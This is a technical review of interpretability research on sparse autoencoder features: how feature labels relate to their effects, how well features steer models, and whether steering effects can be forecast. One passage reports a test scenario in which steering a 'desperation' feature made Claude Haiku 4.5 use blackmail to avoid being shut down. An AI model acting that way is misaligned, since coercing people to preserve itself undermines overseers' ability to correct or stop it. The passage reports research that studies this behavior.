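A feature's inputs and effects can be related even when they differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 Gemma features by hand, using labels that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two labels were similar. In 23% the VocabProj label was a more general version of the MaxAct one, and in another 23% the labels described different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

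A companion blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes a feature whose inputs and effects suggest different labels when read separately. The feature is most active on words for events, such as "Inauguration" and "Election", and promotes "day", "week" and "year". Together, the two lists suggest that it helps the model write phrases like "election year" or "inauguration day". A language model's task is to predict the next token, so it is unsurprising that some features respond to a word by promoting what tends to follow it.

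Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that writes separate descriptions of a feature's inputs, its effects and the link between them, and revises each one until it passes a test. By default, the agent intervenes at the token where the feature is most active, which avoids forcing features on where they would normally be off. Among features of Gemma 2 2B with reliable descriptions of both inputs and effects, 70.7% had effects that differed in meaning from their inputs. The corresponding figure from the manual comparison would be 59%, though the two studies used different criteria for "similar" and "different". Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" but promotes "cute" and "lovely".

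A feature's effects can sometimes help find inputs that activate it. Some Gemma features are "dead", meaning that no text in the usual dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for such features using the tokens that the features promote or suppress, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% in feedforward blocks. In 73% of the successes, one such token at the start of an otherwise empty prompt was enough. They tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, so some successes may have been luck.

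The simplest features to check are those that stand for a single word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated such features in seven combinations of model and SAE, with 208 layers in total. In 178 of these layers, ablation lowered the logit of the feature's own word by a statistically significant amount. The label therefore usually predicts the direction of the effect. (The selection of features favours this result, because the researchers looked for features whose decoder direction was close to the model's embedding of one word.)

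The size of the effect varied with the kind of word and the type of SAE. For common nouns and other content nouns, which made up about half of the features, ablation lowered the word's logit by 0.063 on average, cutting its odds by about 6%. For numbers and digits, the average was 0.522, or about 41%. With one family of SAEs for Llama models, the word ended up within a factor of two of its original rank at least 96% of the time, which suggests that other parts of the activation carried the same information. Cho and colleagues found single-word features from two other SAE families harder to replace. Two features can thus share a correct one-word label and still differ greatly in how much the model depends on them.

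### Why activity leaves effects open

A feature's encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder weights determine what it adds to the activation. These weights can point in different directions. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each feature's encoder weights with the model's input token embeddings, and its decoder weights with the matrix that produces the logits.

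In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the early layers matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none matched a coherent group of output tokens. Matches with input tokens became negligible after the first third of the model, and by the final layer over half of the features promoted a coherent group of output tokens. A label can therefore accurately describe what an early feature detects but give little idea of what the feature will do, because its effects depend on many later layers. In Gemma 2 models, which use the same matrix for input and output tokens, both kinds of match were common in early and late layers and rarer in between.

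These matches come from the weights alone, so Liu and Deng checked the output matches by ablation. Removing a feature that matched a group of output tokens changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a comparison feature of the same size from the same position changed that logit by 0.02 to 0.13.

More generally, a model's behavior on natural text does not always determine how it responds to steering. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that on natural text x₁ varies but x₂ is always zero. One model computes the logit of some token as x₁, and another computes it as x₁ + 5x₂. The two models behave identically on natural text, so every statistic about their features and outputs is the same there. But steering that adds 1 to both numbers raises the logit by 1 in the first model and by 6 in the second.

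Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* If an intervention moves activations in a direction along which the observed ones never vary, then observed activations and outputs can't determine the size or even the sign of its effect, unless something else limits how the model might respond. In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay in such directions, partly because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time. Eleven points can vary along at most 10 independent directions, and an activation has thousands of dimensions. More prompts would cover more directions, but not necessarily the one a researcher wants to steer along.

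Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example they picked after the fact. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked features by how informative their activity was about the model's answers. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, even though it altered the activation four times as much as ablating the feature ranked 23rd. Ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the answer.

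### Two features for "green"

A researcher with access to a model's weights can study a feature's connections as well as its activity. A feature affects the output partly through later features, and the weights show which ones it is connected to. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) used these connections to distinguish features that otherwise look alike. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's feedforward blocks.

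A model asked for the color of grass in one word answered "Green". Two of the features active on this prompt, A and B, seemed to stand for green. Both were most active on similar passages, mainly code about the color green, and the tokens they promoted directly were all related to green. They were in similar middle layers and active on the same token of the prompt. MaxAct and VocabProj would each probably have given them the same label. Yet inhibiting feature B changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting feature A left it unchanged.

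For each feature, Goel and colleagues then listed the later features most strongly connected to it, giving more weight to pairs that are often active together. Feature A was connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colors in software. Some of these features predict the next digits of a code. Feature B was connected to features for naming colors in various languages, including one that makes the model output "green".

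If feature A helps the model produce hex codes, inhibiting it should change the answer when that answer is a hex code. The researchers asked for the hex value of green, and the model answered 00FF00. When they inhibited feature A, the model answered 0000FF, which is blue. The label "green" was therefore not exactly wrong for feature A, but it left out the kind of prompt on which the feature affects the answer. Ablating the feature on the grass prompt alone would also have misleadingly suggested that it does nothing.

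The same approach helped in a test scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could use blackmail to prevent it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers had found several features that seemed to be about desperation. Most were connected to features for discussing desperation, and only one to features for acting on it. Amplifying that one made the model use blackmail, while amplifying any of the others had no effect.

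To find out whether connections help more generally, Goel and colleagues put together 10 groups of 3 to 5 features. The features in a group looked alike, but only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one, using different kinds of information. The score is the normalized rank of the correct feature,

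(rank − 1) / (number of features − 1)

which is 0 if the correct feature comes first and 1 if it comes last.

| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating passages | 0.457 |
| Passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Passages and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Guessing would score 0.5. With n features, a guesser is equally likely to give the correct one any rank from 1 to n, so its average rank is (n + 1)/2, and

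((n + 1)/2 − 1) / (n − 1) = 1/2

whatever the size of the group. In a group of five, guessing would put the correct feature at an average rank of 3. A score of 0.457 corresponds to an average rank of 2.8, and 0.355 to 2.4.

Passages and promoted tokens did poorly partly because the researchers chose features that these descriptions fail to tell apart. The result doesn't mean that top passages are nearly useless for an ordinary pair of features. The sample is also very small, at 30 to 50 features. Opus ranked each group 6 to 10 times with the features in different orders, but repeated rankings of the same group are not independent evidence. If Opus always gave a group the same ranking, the average score from guessing over ten groups would have a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.13. Even the best score, 0.355, would then be only a little more than one standard deviation better than guessing.

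## Do more interpretable features steer a model better?

Suppose a researcher wants a model to write about baseball and has a large dictionary of labelled features. They would naturally choose a feature labelled "baseball" with a high label score, which researchers would call interpretable. This is sensible only if features with high label scores also tend to steer well. Most studies of this question measure steering with the same benchmark, *AxBench* (2025).

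### Scoring a steered text

The benchmark pairs SAE features with concepts based on their labels. A model receives ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem, while the researcher steers it toward the concept. Another language model then gives each text three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. The concept rating C measures how well the text incorporates the concept, the instruction rating I whether it is related to the instruction, and the fluency rating F whether it reads naturally. The steering score is their harmonic mean:

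score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A fluent, relevant text that mentions the concept weakly (ratings of 1, 2 and 2) scores 1.5. Without the mention it scores 0, although the ordinary average of its ratings would be 1.33. Weak steering tends to leave the concept out and strong steering tends to ruin the text, so researchers try several strengths on some of the instructions, then score the best strength on the rest.

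The table gives *AxBench*'s results for Gemma 2 9B at two layers, as reprinted in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025).

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.186 | 0.143 |

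Prompting means asking the model to include the concept. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on texts that contain the concept, while LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. ReFT-r1 learns one direction that both detects the concept and steers toward it. Difference in means, the simplest of the trained methods, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and steers along the result. It still did better than the SAE features at both layers, though only slightly at layer 31 compared with layer 20.

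If the other two ratings were always perfect, a score of 0.191 would mean that the concept appeared in only 10 to 13% of the texts. Choosing the feature with the highest AUC for detecting the concept in labelled examples did not help.

The ratings are open to dispute. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found several texts that got a concept rating of 0 even though they came close to the intended topic or fully matched it. In a small trial, students gave some texts higher ratings than the language model did, but there was no clear sign that the model's ratings favoured one steering method over another.

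### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues argue that SAE features did badly partly because many of them were the wrong features to steer with. They start from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most, found with the same projection as the VocabProj labels. To get the input score, they take up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and note the most active token in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are also among the promoted ones:

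S_in = (activating tokens that are also promoted) / (all activating tokens)

For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the best-ranked of the 20 promoted tokens. If it has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability p, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

S_out = P(steered) − P(normal)

A token with a substantial probability ranks near the top of the vocabulary, so the bracketed term is close to 1 and the output score is roughly the increase in that token's probability. Neither score uses a written label.

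One feature in layer 8 is active on forms of the word "primary" and also promotes them. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Steering with it at medium strength made the model continue "She saw a" with a sentence about a teacher, and at high strength the model mostly repeated "school". A feature in layer 22 promotes forms of "hair" but has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

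Steering with the "primary" feature makes the model write as if the previous word had been "primary". The output score doesn't capture this effect because it only counts the tokens that the feature promotes directly. Features with high scores on both measures can behave similarly. For example, steering with a feature whose top promoted token was "contact" produced text full of "lenses", a word further down the feature's list of promoted tokens.

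Across 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, input scores were high and output scores were near zero in the first half of the layers. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Most features scored high on at most one of the two.

Features with high output scores also produced more of their promoted tokens when Arad and colleagues steered with them. The average 20-token text contained 0.5 to 0.6 such tokens without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 when they used only features with an output score of at least 0.9. This is weak evidence on its own, because the selection and the test are based on the same tokens. *AxBench* is a better test, since its rater judges the text against a written concept.

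### What the filter changes

For Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues scored the benchmark's features without a filter and then with increasingly strict minimum output scores.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layer 20, the strictest filter raised the average by 86%, although the score did not rise steadily with the threshold. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as nearly threefold because they compare their filtered score of 0.546 with the 0.191 that *AxBench* reported, rather than with their own unfiltered score. They also put the filtered score at 90.7% of the best comparable method's, but that is its ratio to LoRA's 0.602. The method they treat as comparable is ReFT-r1, which scored 0.630, so the correct figure is 87%.

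Every concept in the benchmark has one feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept. Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts survive, but their averages set a limit. If a share k of the concepts survives with an average of 0.546, and the others score at least 0, then

0.546 × k ≤ 0.293

which makes k at most 54%. The strictest filter must therefore have removed nearly half of the layer 20 concepts, and possibly far more. For someone who needs to steer toward one of those, the filter gives a useful warning but no better feature.

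Arad and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from *AxBench*, so those scores are averages over the full list of concepts, not just the surviving ones. If the surviving concepts are easier to write about, prompting and LoRA would do better on them too. Similarly, scores for both prompting and SAE features rose when Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the benchmark's concepts with simpler ones.

The scores may not even be on the same scale. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, *AxBench* computes the harmonic mean for each text and then averages over texts. Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five test texts and then compute the harmonic mean, which can never give a lower result and often gives a higher one. Suppose all five texts are fluent and relevant, and one of them fully incorporates the concept while the others leave it out. Averaging last gives 2/5 = 0.4. Averaging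 first gives a concept rating of 0.4 and a score of

3 / (1/0.4 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 0.86

This could explain some of the difference between the two unfiltered results, 0.191 and 0.293. Arad and colleagues suggest it may come from newly sampled instructions or unstable ratings, and they also used another rater, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of this affects their comparison of filtered and unfiltered features, which shows that the output score picks out features that steer better. But the comparison with supervised methods remains unsettled. In the abstract of the conference version, Arad and colleagues describe their result as "matching the performance of existing supervised methods", yet even the filtered features scored below LoRA and LoReFT at both layers.

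### Ninety autoencoders

The output score directly measures the effect of an intervention. Wang and colleagues tested whether the label score, which requires no intervention, could serve the same purpose. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B), five SAE architectures and six sparsity levels, ranging from about 50 to 820 active features per token. Each SAE had about 16,000 features and was trained on activations from a middle layer. For each SAE, they calculated the average label score and the average steering score of 100 features.

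They compared the two averages using Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of SAEs. A pair is concordant if the SAE with the higher label score also has the higher steering score, and discordant if it has the lower one. Without ties,

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The share of concordant pairs is (1 + τ)/2.

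Over all 90 SAEs, tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means average label score and steering ranked about 65% of pairs the same way (2,600 of 4,005), compared with 50% expected by chance. The confidence interval corresponds to 58% to 71% of pairs. An SAE with a higher average label score is therefore somewhat more likely to steer better, but choosing between two SAEs by label score would be wrong about one time in three.

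The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

| Active features per token | Tau | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first row's correlation differs clearly from zero (p = 0.003). The average across the rows is 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.36, so the link is weaker among SAEs of similar sparsity than among all 90. Sparsity probably raises both scores, which would explain part of the overall link. More accurate reconstruction tends to require more active features, and the SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately had lower label scores (tau of about −0.4) and lower steering scores (about −0.2), which is consistent with this explanation.

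Tau also varied by architecture. It was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four of the architectures but −0.20 for gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.

Both scores also depend on the feature's label. The rater checks a steered text against that label, so a wrong label can lower the steering score of a feature that has a strong and consistent effect. Some of the positive link between the scores may therefore reflect how accurate the labels are rather than how well the features steer.

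### Selecting features by token confidence

Most features in these SAEs hardly steered at all. The average steering score was 0.133 to 0.171, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a quick way to find the useful ones. They amplify a feature on the neutral prompt "From my experience," and measure how much the probability of the likeliest next token changes:

C = −log p(likeliest token)

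ΔC = C(amplified) − C(normal)

Token confidence, C, is the average of −log p over the k likeliest tokens. The best results came from k = 1, where C is −log p for the likeliest token and a higher C means a less confident model. If amplifying a feature raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.6, ΔC is −1.10, and if it lowers it to 0.05, ΔC is 1.39. Both would count as large changes. Unlike the output score, ΔC doesn't depend on which token becomes likelier, so it measures the size of an effect and not its content.

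| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that selecting features by token confidence improves steering by 52.52% compared with selecting them by output score. That figure is a difference in percentage points. On average, selection by token confidence raised the steering score by 128% compared with no selection, and selection by output score raised it by 75%. The relative gains over output score, calculated from the table, are smaller, at 41%, 37% and 13%. The output score did better in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and architecture.

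Part of the gain may come from how they chose the features. For each SAE, they formed several sets of features with extreme values of ΔC, some with only one to five features, measured how well each set steered the model, and kept the best. The best of several small sets will look good partly by luck, even if ΔC doesn't predict how well features steer. Comparing it with the best of the same number of random sets would show how much of the gain is due to ΔC.

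### Does the link vanish?

Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that the correlation between interpretability and steering "vanishes" after this selection and "can even become negative". In the preprint, their evidence was a tau of −0.069 between an SAE's label score and its percentage gain from selection. But a percentage gain depends on the starting point. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and another's from 0.10 to 0.30. The first steers better both before and after selection, but it gains 100% while the other gains 200%. If the first also has the higher label score, the correlation between label score and percentage gain is perfectly negative, even though the SAE with better labels still steers better. The preprint's analysis therefore could not show that the original correlation had disappeared.

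In the ICLR 2026 version, Wang and colleagues replaced the percentage gain with the steering score after selection. Tau changed from −0.069 to 0.082, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.22. This means about 54% of pairs were ranked the same way, which is not clearly different from chance. The new analysis supports a weaker link after selection, but the interval allows for a modest positive one. For the TopK architecture, tau rose to 0.47 after selection, though one such result among 14 subgroups could be chance.

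Even the corrected analysis compares whole SAEs. The label score is still the average over 100 features, while the steering score now comes from the few features selected. If the best-labelled of those few were also the best at steering, this analysis could miss it, so it can't support Wang and colleagues' claim that interpretability is "at best irrelevant" for the most effective steering features. Selection also leaves fewer features to average over, which makes the steering score noisier and would weaken any correlation.

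### Single features

The conference version also tests single features, which is more relevant to a researcher choosing a feature to steer with. Wang and colleagues steered with only the 10% of features with the highest label scores. The average steering score was 35% lower than with all the features for Gemma 2 2B, 19% lower for Gemma 2 9B, and 10% higher for Qwen, where the increase came mostly from one architecture. Features with high label scores ranged from useless to very effective for steering, and the most effective features had label scores across almost the whole range.

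The label score is noisy, which makes a weak relationship hard to interpret. The score is the share of correct guesses on 14 passages, 4 drawn from the feature's activating passages and 10 chosen at random. A scorer that always answers "inactive" would get about 0.71 (10 out of 14) if none of the random passages activate the feature. This formula, plain accuracy, failed both tests by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, and label scores for single features were barely consistent across samples in the study by van der Ben and colleagues. A better measure of label quality might correlate more strongly with steering.

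The steering score has a weakness of its own when the label is vague. Wang and colleagues contrast two Gemma 2 2B features:

| Label | Label score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| The symbol "pi" in mathematical expressions | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Words related to actions or processes in various contexts | 0.57 | 1.32 |

The second feature is presented as hard to explain but clearly steerable. With this feature amplified, the model wrote about a shop planning to open a new branch. Nearly any text contains words for actions or processes, and the rater sees only the steered text, so an unsteered text might have earned a similar concept rating. The label's score of 0.57 is also below the 0.71 for always answering "inactive". The feature may steer strongly toward something, but this example does not show that it steers toward its label. A label like "pi" has the opposite problem, since few ordinary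 instructions leave room for the symbol. Vague labels could therefore both lower label scores and raise steering scores, which would hide a positive link between how well a feature is understood and how well it steers.

Vague labels probably aren't the whole explanation, though, because Paulo and colleagues found a slightly negative relation even with intervention scoring, which compares altered text with normal text.

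### Features for topics

Jørgensen and Hansen found a closer link between labels and steering after replacing the labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They took posts from 11 of its forums and calculated the share of each post's tokens on which each feature was active. For every feature and tag, they then measured how well that share predicted the tag, using a version of F1 adjusted to make common and rare tags comparable. After removing rare tags and any feature with an output score below 0.001, they kept the 50 best pairs.

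Steering with these features incorporated their concepts nearly as well as prompting did. For several forums, the overall steering score was about equal to LoRA's published score, though below prompting's. The filter on output scores helped only modestly. Even without it, and with the original Neuronpedia labels, the features chosen this way steered better than random ones. Jørgensen and Hansen call this surprising, because most of their procedure is based only on when a feature is active.

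The kind of feature may explain this. A feature that is active throughout posts about baseball follows the topic of a text, and text about baseball usually stays on that topic, so the feature's inputs and effects should fit the same label. The word "primary" is usually followed by a different word, so a label that fits the inputs of a feature for "primary" may not fit its effects.

Jørgensen and Hansen could also choose which topics to test, an advantage the SAE methods in *AxBench* did not have. Choosing features by AUC had failed there, but that method had to supply a feature for every concept on the list, including concepts that no feature captured well. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength separately for each feature and adjusted two selection settings to raise concept ratings. They did that tuning only on layer 32, but the method also worked on layer 17.

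Very sparse SAEs, with about 10 active features per token, had little advantage over denser ones, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had suggested. The two results are compatible, because one is about how well selected features steer and the other is about how closely average label scores track average steering scores. Both studies also average steering results over a set of instructions, which can hide large differences in a feature's effect across contexts.

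## Can a feature's steering effect be predicted in advance?

An average steering score can look good even if steering backfires on many prompts. If steering moves the score 3 points toward the target on half the prompts and 1 point away from it on the other half, the average is still a gain of 1 point.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed how common this is. They steered with differences in means instead of SAE features. They tested 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a single behavior, and recorded for each question

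m = logit(answer that shows the behavior) − logit(other answer)

They measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results for each question. A positive slope means that steering works as intended, and a negative slope means that it has the opposite effect. On several question sets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions.

The format of the questions explains part of this. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was "B" rather than "A", or "Yes" rather than "No", although Tan and colleagues had balanced these answers in the training examples. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts also tended to work under new instructions, though less well on average.

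Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering moved about a third of answers the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. Each training question gives one difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. When the differences pointed in similar directions, which can be checked before steering, the vector had a larger effect and moved fewer answers the wrong way.

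The length of the average difference seems to be less informative. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship between that length and steering quality across 50 behaviors. The two findings are compatible, since widely scattered differences can still have a long average.

Forecasts for steering vectors can be quite accurate. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured how accessible a concept was at earlier layers by applying the matrix that produces the logits to those layers' activations. Across 24 families of concepts in five models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked. But an SAE feature doesn't come with labelled examples of what it should do, as a steering vector does, so a forecast has to rely on the feature itself.

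### The same feature in many contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ask whether an SAE feature even has a single effect to forecast. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, ablates the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active. In each context, they run the model twice from the SAE's reconstruction x̂, once with the feature and once without it, and subtract the logits:

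Δ = logits(x̂ − fᵢ(x) dᵢ) − logits(x̂)

Both runs start from x̂, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't count as part of the feature's effect. The activation always changes along the same direction, dᵢ, but the direction of the resulting change in the logits may vary between prompts, because later layers process the activation change together with the rest of the prompt.

They then scale every Δ to length one, call the result v, and average the similarity over all pairs of the n contexts:

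C = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ vⱼ · vₖ, for j ≠ k

C is 1 if the feature changes the logits in the same direction every time, and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. Hoang and colleagues count a feature as having a single direction of effect if C is at least 0.80. This is a demanding standard. If nine of ten effects are identical and the tenth is their exact opposite, C is only 0.6, because 72 of the 90 ordered pairs have a similarity of 1 and the other 18 have −1.

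Features that miss the threshold are checked for looser patterns. Their effects may lie along one line but point in opposite directions, form a few separate clusters, or vary within a few dimensions.

### Facts and operations

Hoang and colleagues compare two kinds of features in Gemma 2 2B, using three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. They expected features tied to fixed facts to have the more consistent effects. They found these features with RAVEL, a test of whether researchers can change one fact in a model's activations without disturbing related ones. The model continues "The city of Paris is located in the country of" with "France", and the same sentence about Tokyo with "Japan". An interchange intervention copies feature values from the Tokyo prompt into the Paris prompt. If those features encode only the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give the right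 language and continent for Paris. An automatic search selects the features needed for this swap.

The other kind of feature serves an operation, such as copying. In one task, the model reads a string of random words, finds an earlier occurrence of the last few, and repeats the word that came next. Another uses invented rules, such as "Every storpist is a stopin". In a third, the model matches trigger words to a label. The fourth, translation, combines an operation with stored knowledge. For each task, Hoang and colleagues kept the features that were active at the end of at least 90% of the prompts, whatever words the prompts contained.

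These features affect the model's behavior. In the trigger-word task, ablating nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at about 94%. The table combines results from the three SAEs and shows how consistent the effects of single features were.

| Effects across contexts | Fact features | Operation features |
|---|---|---|
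| One direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| One line, both ways, or a few clusters | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| A few dimensions | 2,032 (19.1%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Diffuse | 2,589 (24.4%) | 74 (31.0%) |
| No pattern assigned | 5,960 (56.1%) | 159 (66.5%) |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Almost no fact feature or operation feature had a single direction of effect. The effects of fact features more often stayed within a few dimensions, which was the main difference between the two kinds. The totals exclude 8,750 fact features with too little evidence to classify, and they count an operation feature once for each task it was selected for.

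The operation features show that a feature can have a clear label and a real effect without promoting the same output in every prompt. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Ablating it should lower the logit for whichever word is being copied, such as "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The label "copying" fits both cases, but steering adds the same direction every time, and that direction doesn't specify which word to copy.

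Similarly for facts, Hoang and colleagues suggest that ablating a feature for France might favor another country in one sentence and another language in the next. For example, inhibiting the hex-code feature that Goel and colleagues identified by its downstream connections changed the answer only when the answer was a color code.

These shares probably understate how useful the features are for narrow purposes, because C gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary. Suppose ablating a feature always lowers the logit for "France" by 1, and also shifts each of Gemma's 256,000 tokens by about 0.01 in an unrelated way each time. The small shifts add up to a squared length of 256,000 × 0.01² = 25.6, so the similarity between two contexts is about

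1 / (1 + 25.6) = 0.04

The method would find no shared direction, even though the effect on "France" is the same every time. A researcher who cares about one answer should measure the logit for that answer directly.

The search for fact features was also loose. For one SAE, it kept 12,900 features, a fifth of the dictionary, and many of these may have little to do with countries. All the results come from one layer of one small model, and from ablation rather than amplification.

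### Forecasting side effects

Some features are still more consistent than others, and knowing which ones before steering with them would save work. Computing the output score requires an intervention, though only on one neutral prompt. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to make predictions without intervening, using 300 SAE features in each of four models.

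Duan first steered by adding each feature to the activation at a fixed strength and measured the effects. Stability is the average similarity between the logit change in one context and the mean change over all contexts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05. Some comparisons divide this number by the size of the logit change.

The predictors are computed from the SAE's weights and from ordinary text. One is crowding, which measures how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles those of its nearest neighbours. Another is the logit footprint, the size of the feature's direct projection onto the vocabulary. Others include the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, how often the feature is active, and which features are active alongside it. Duan fitted a linear model to some of the features and used it to predict the steering effects of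 the rest. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured effects, using every predictor except how strongly the feature activates.

| Model | Stability | Collateral | Best single predictor of a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding (0.47 with collateral) |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Logit footprint (0.39 with collateral) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Encoder length (0.35 with stability) |
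| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Logit footprint (0.46 with collateral) |

The method worked to some degree in every model, but the most useful predictor differed between models. So a researcher can't apply a rule from GPT-2 to Gemma. For a new model, they would have to steer with a few hundred features and fit the predictor before forecasting the effects of the rest.

Duan also tested whether the forecasts help someone choose features. For each language model, Duan used the linear model to pick 25 to 32 features predicted to steer cleanly and an equal number predicted not to, then steered with both groups on new text. Collateral here is per unit of logit change, and an asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant before correcting for multiple tests.

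| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538* | 3.49 / 4.01* |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 / 0.803* | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281* |

The chosen features did better on both stability and collateral only in GPT-2, and the collateral result there did not hold under the strictest correction. In Gemma, the chosen features, which should have been clean, were slightly less stable and had only 4% less collateral. In Llama, they had a quarter less collateral, but stability was about 0.2 in both groups, so even the chosen features had quite different effects from one context to the next.

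The stability scores in this table also ignore sign, so a complete reversal counts as perfect agreement. This doesn't change the averages for GPT-2 and Pythia, but the score isn't designed to detect the backfiring that Tan and colleagues found.

The forecasts depend on the SAE as well as the model. When Duan replaced the Llama SAEs with ones four times as large, the predictors still beat simple baselines, but choosing features by forecast no longer reduced collateral. Selection improved stability instead, but only when the logit footprint was the predictor.

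### Forecasting the strength needed

A related question is how strongly a researcher must amplify a feature to get a given result. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested features at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest strength at which each one raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

Khan and colleagues expected crowded features to need less steering strength. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of c, adding α times one of them also pushes the activation by about αc along the other, which adds to the steering effect if the other also promotes refusal. They measured crowding as a feature's average similarity to its 50 nearest decoder directions. The table gives the rank correlation between crowding and the strength needed, with layers in brackets. A negative correlation supports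 their hypothesis.

| Model and SAE | All features | Only features that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (20) | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B (20), larger SAE | −0.39 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B (22) | −0.22 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B (24) | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B (20) | −0.52 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B (36) | −0.26 | −0.33 |
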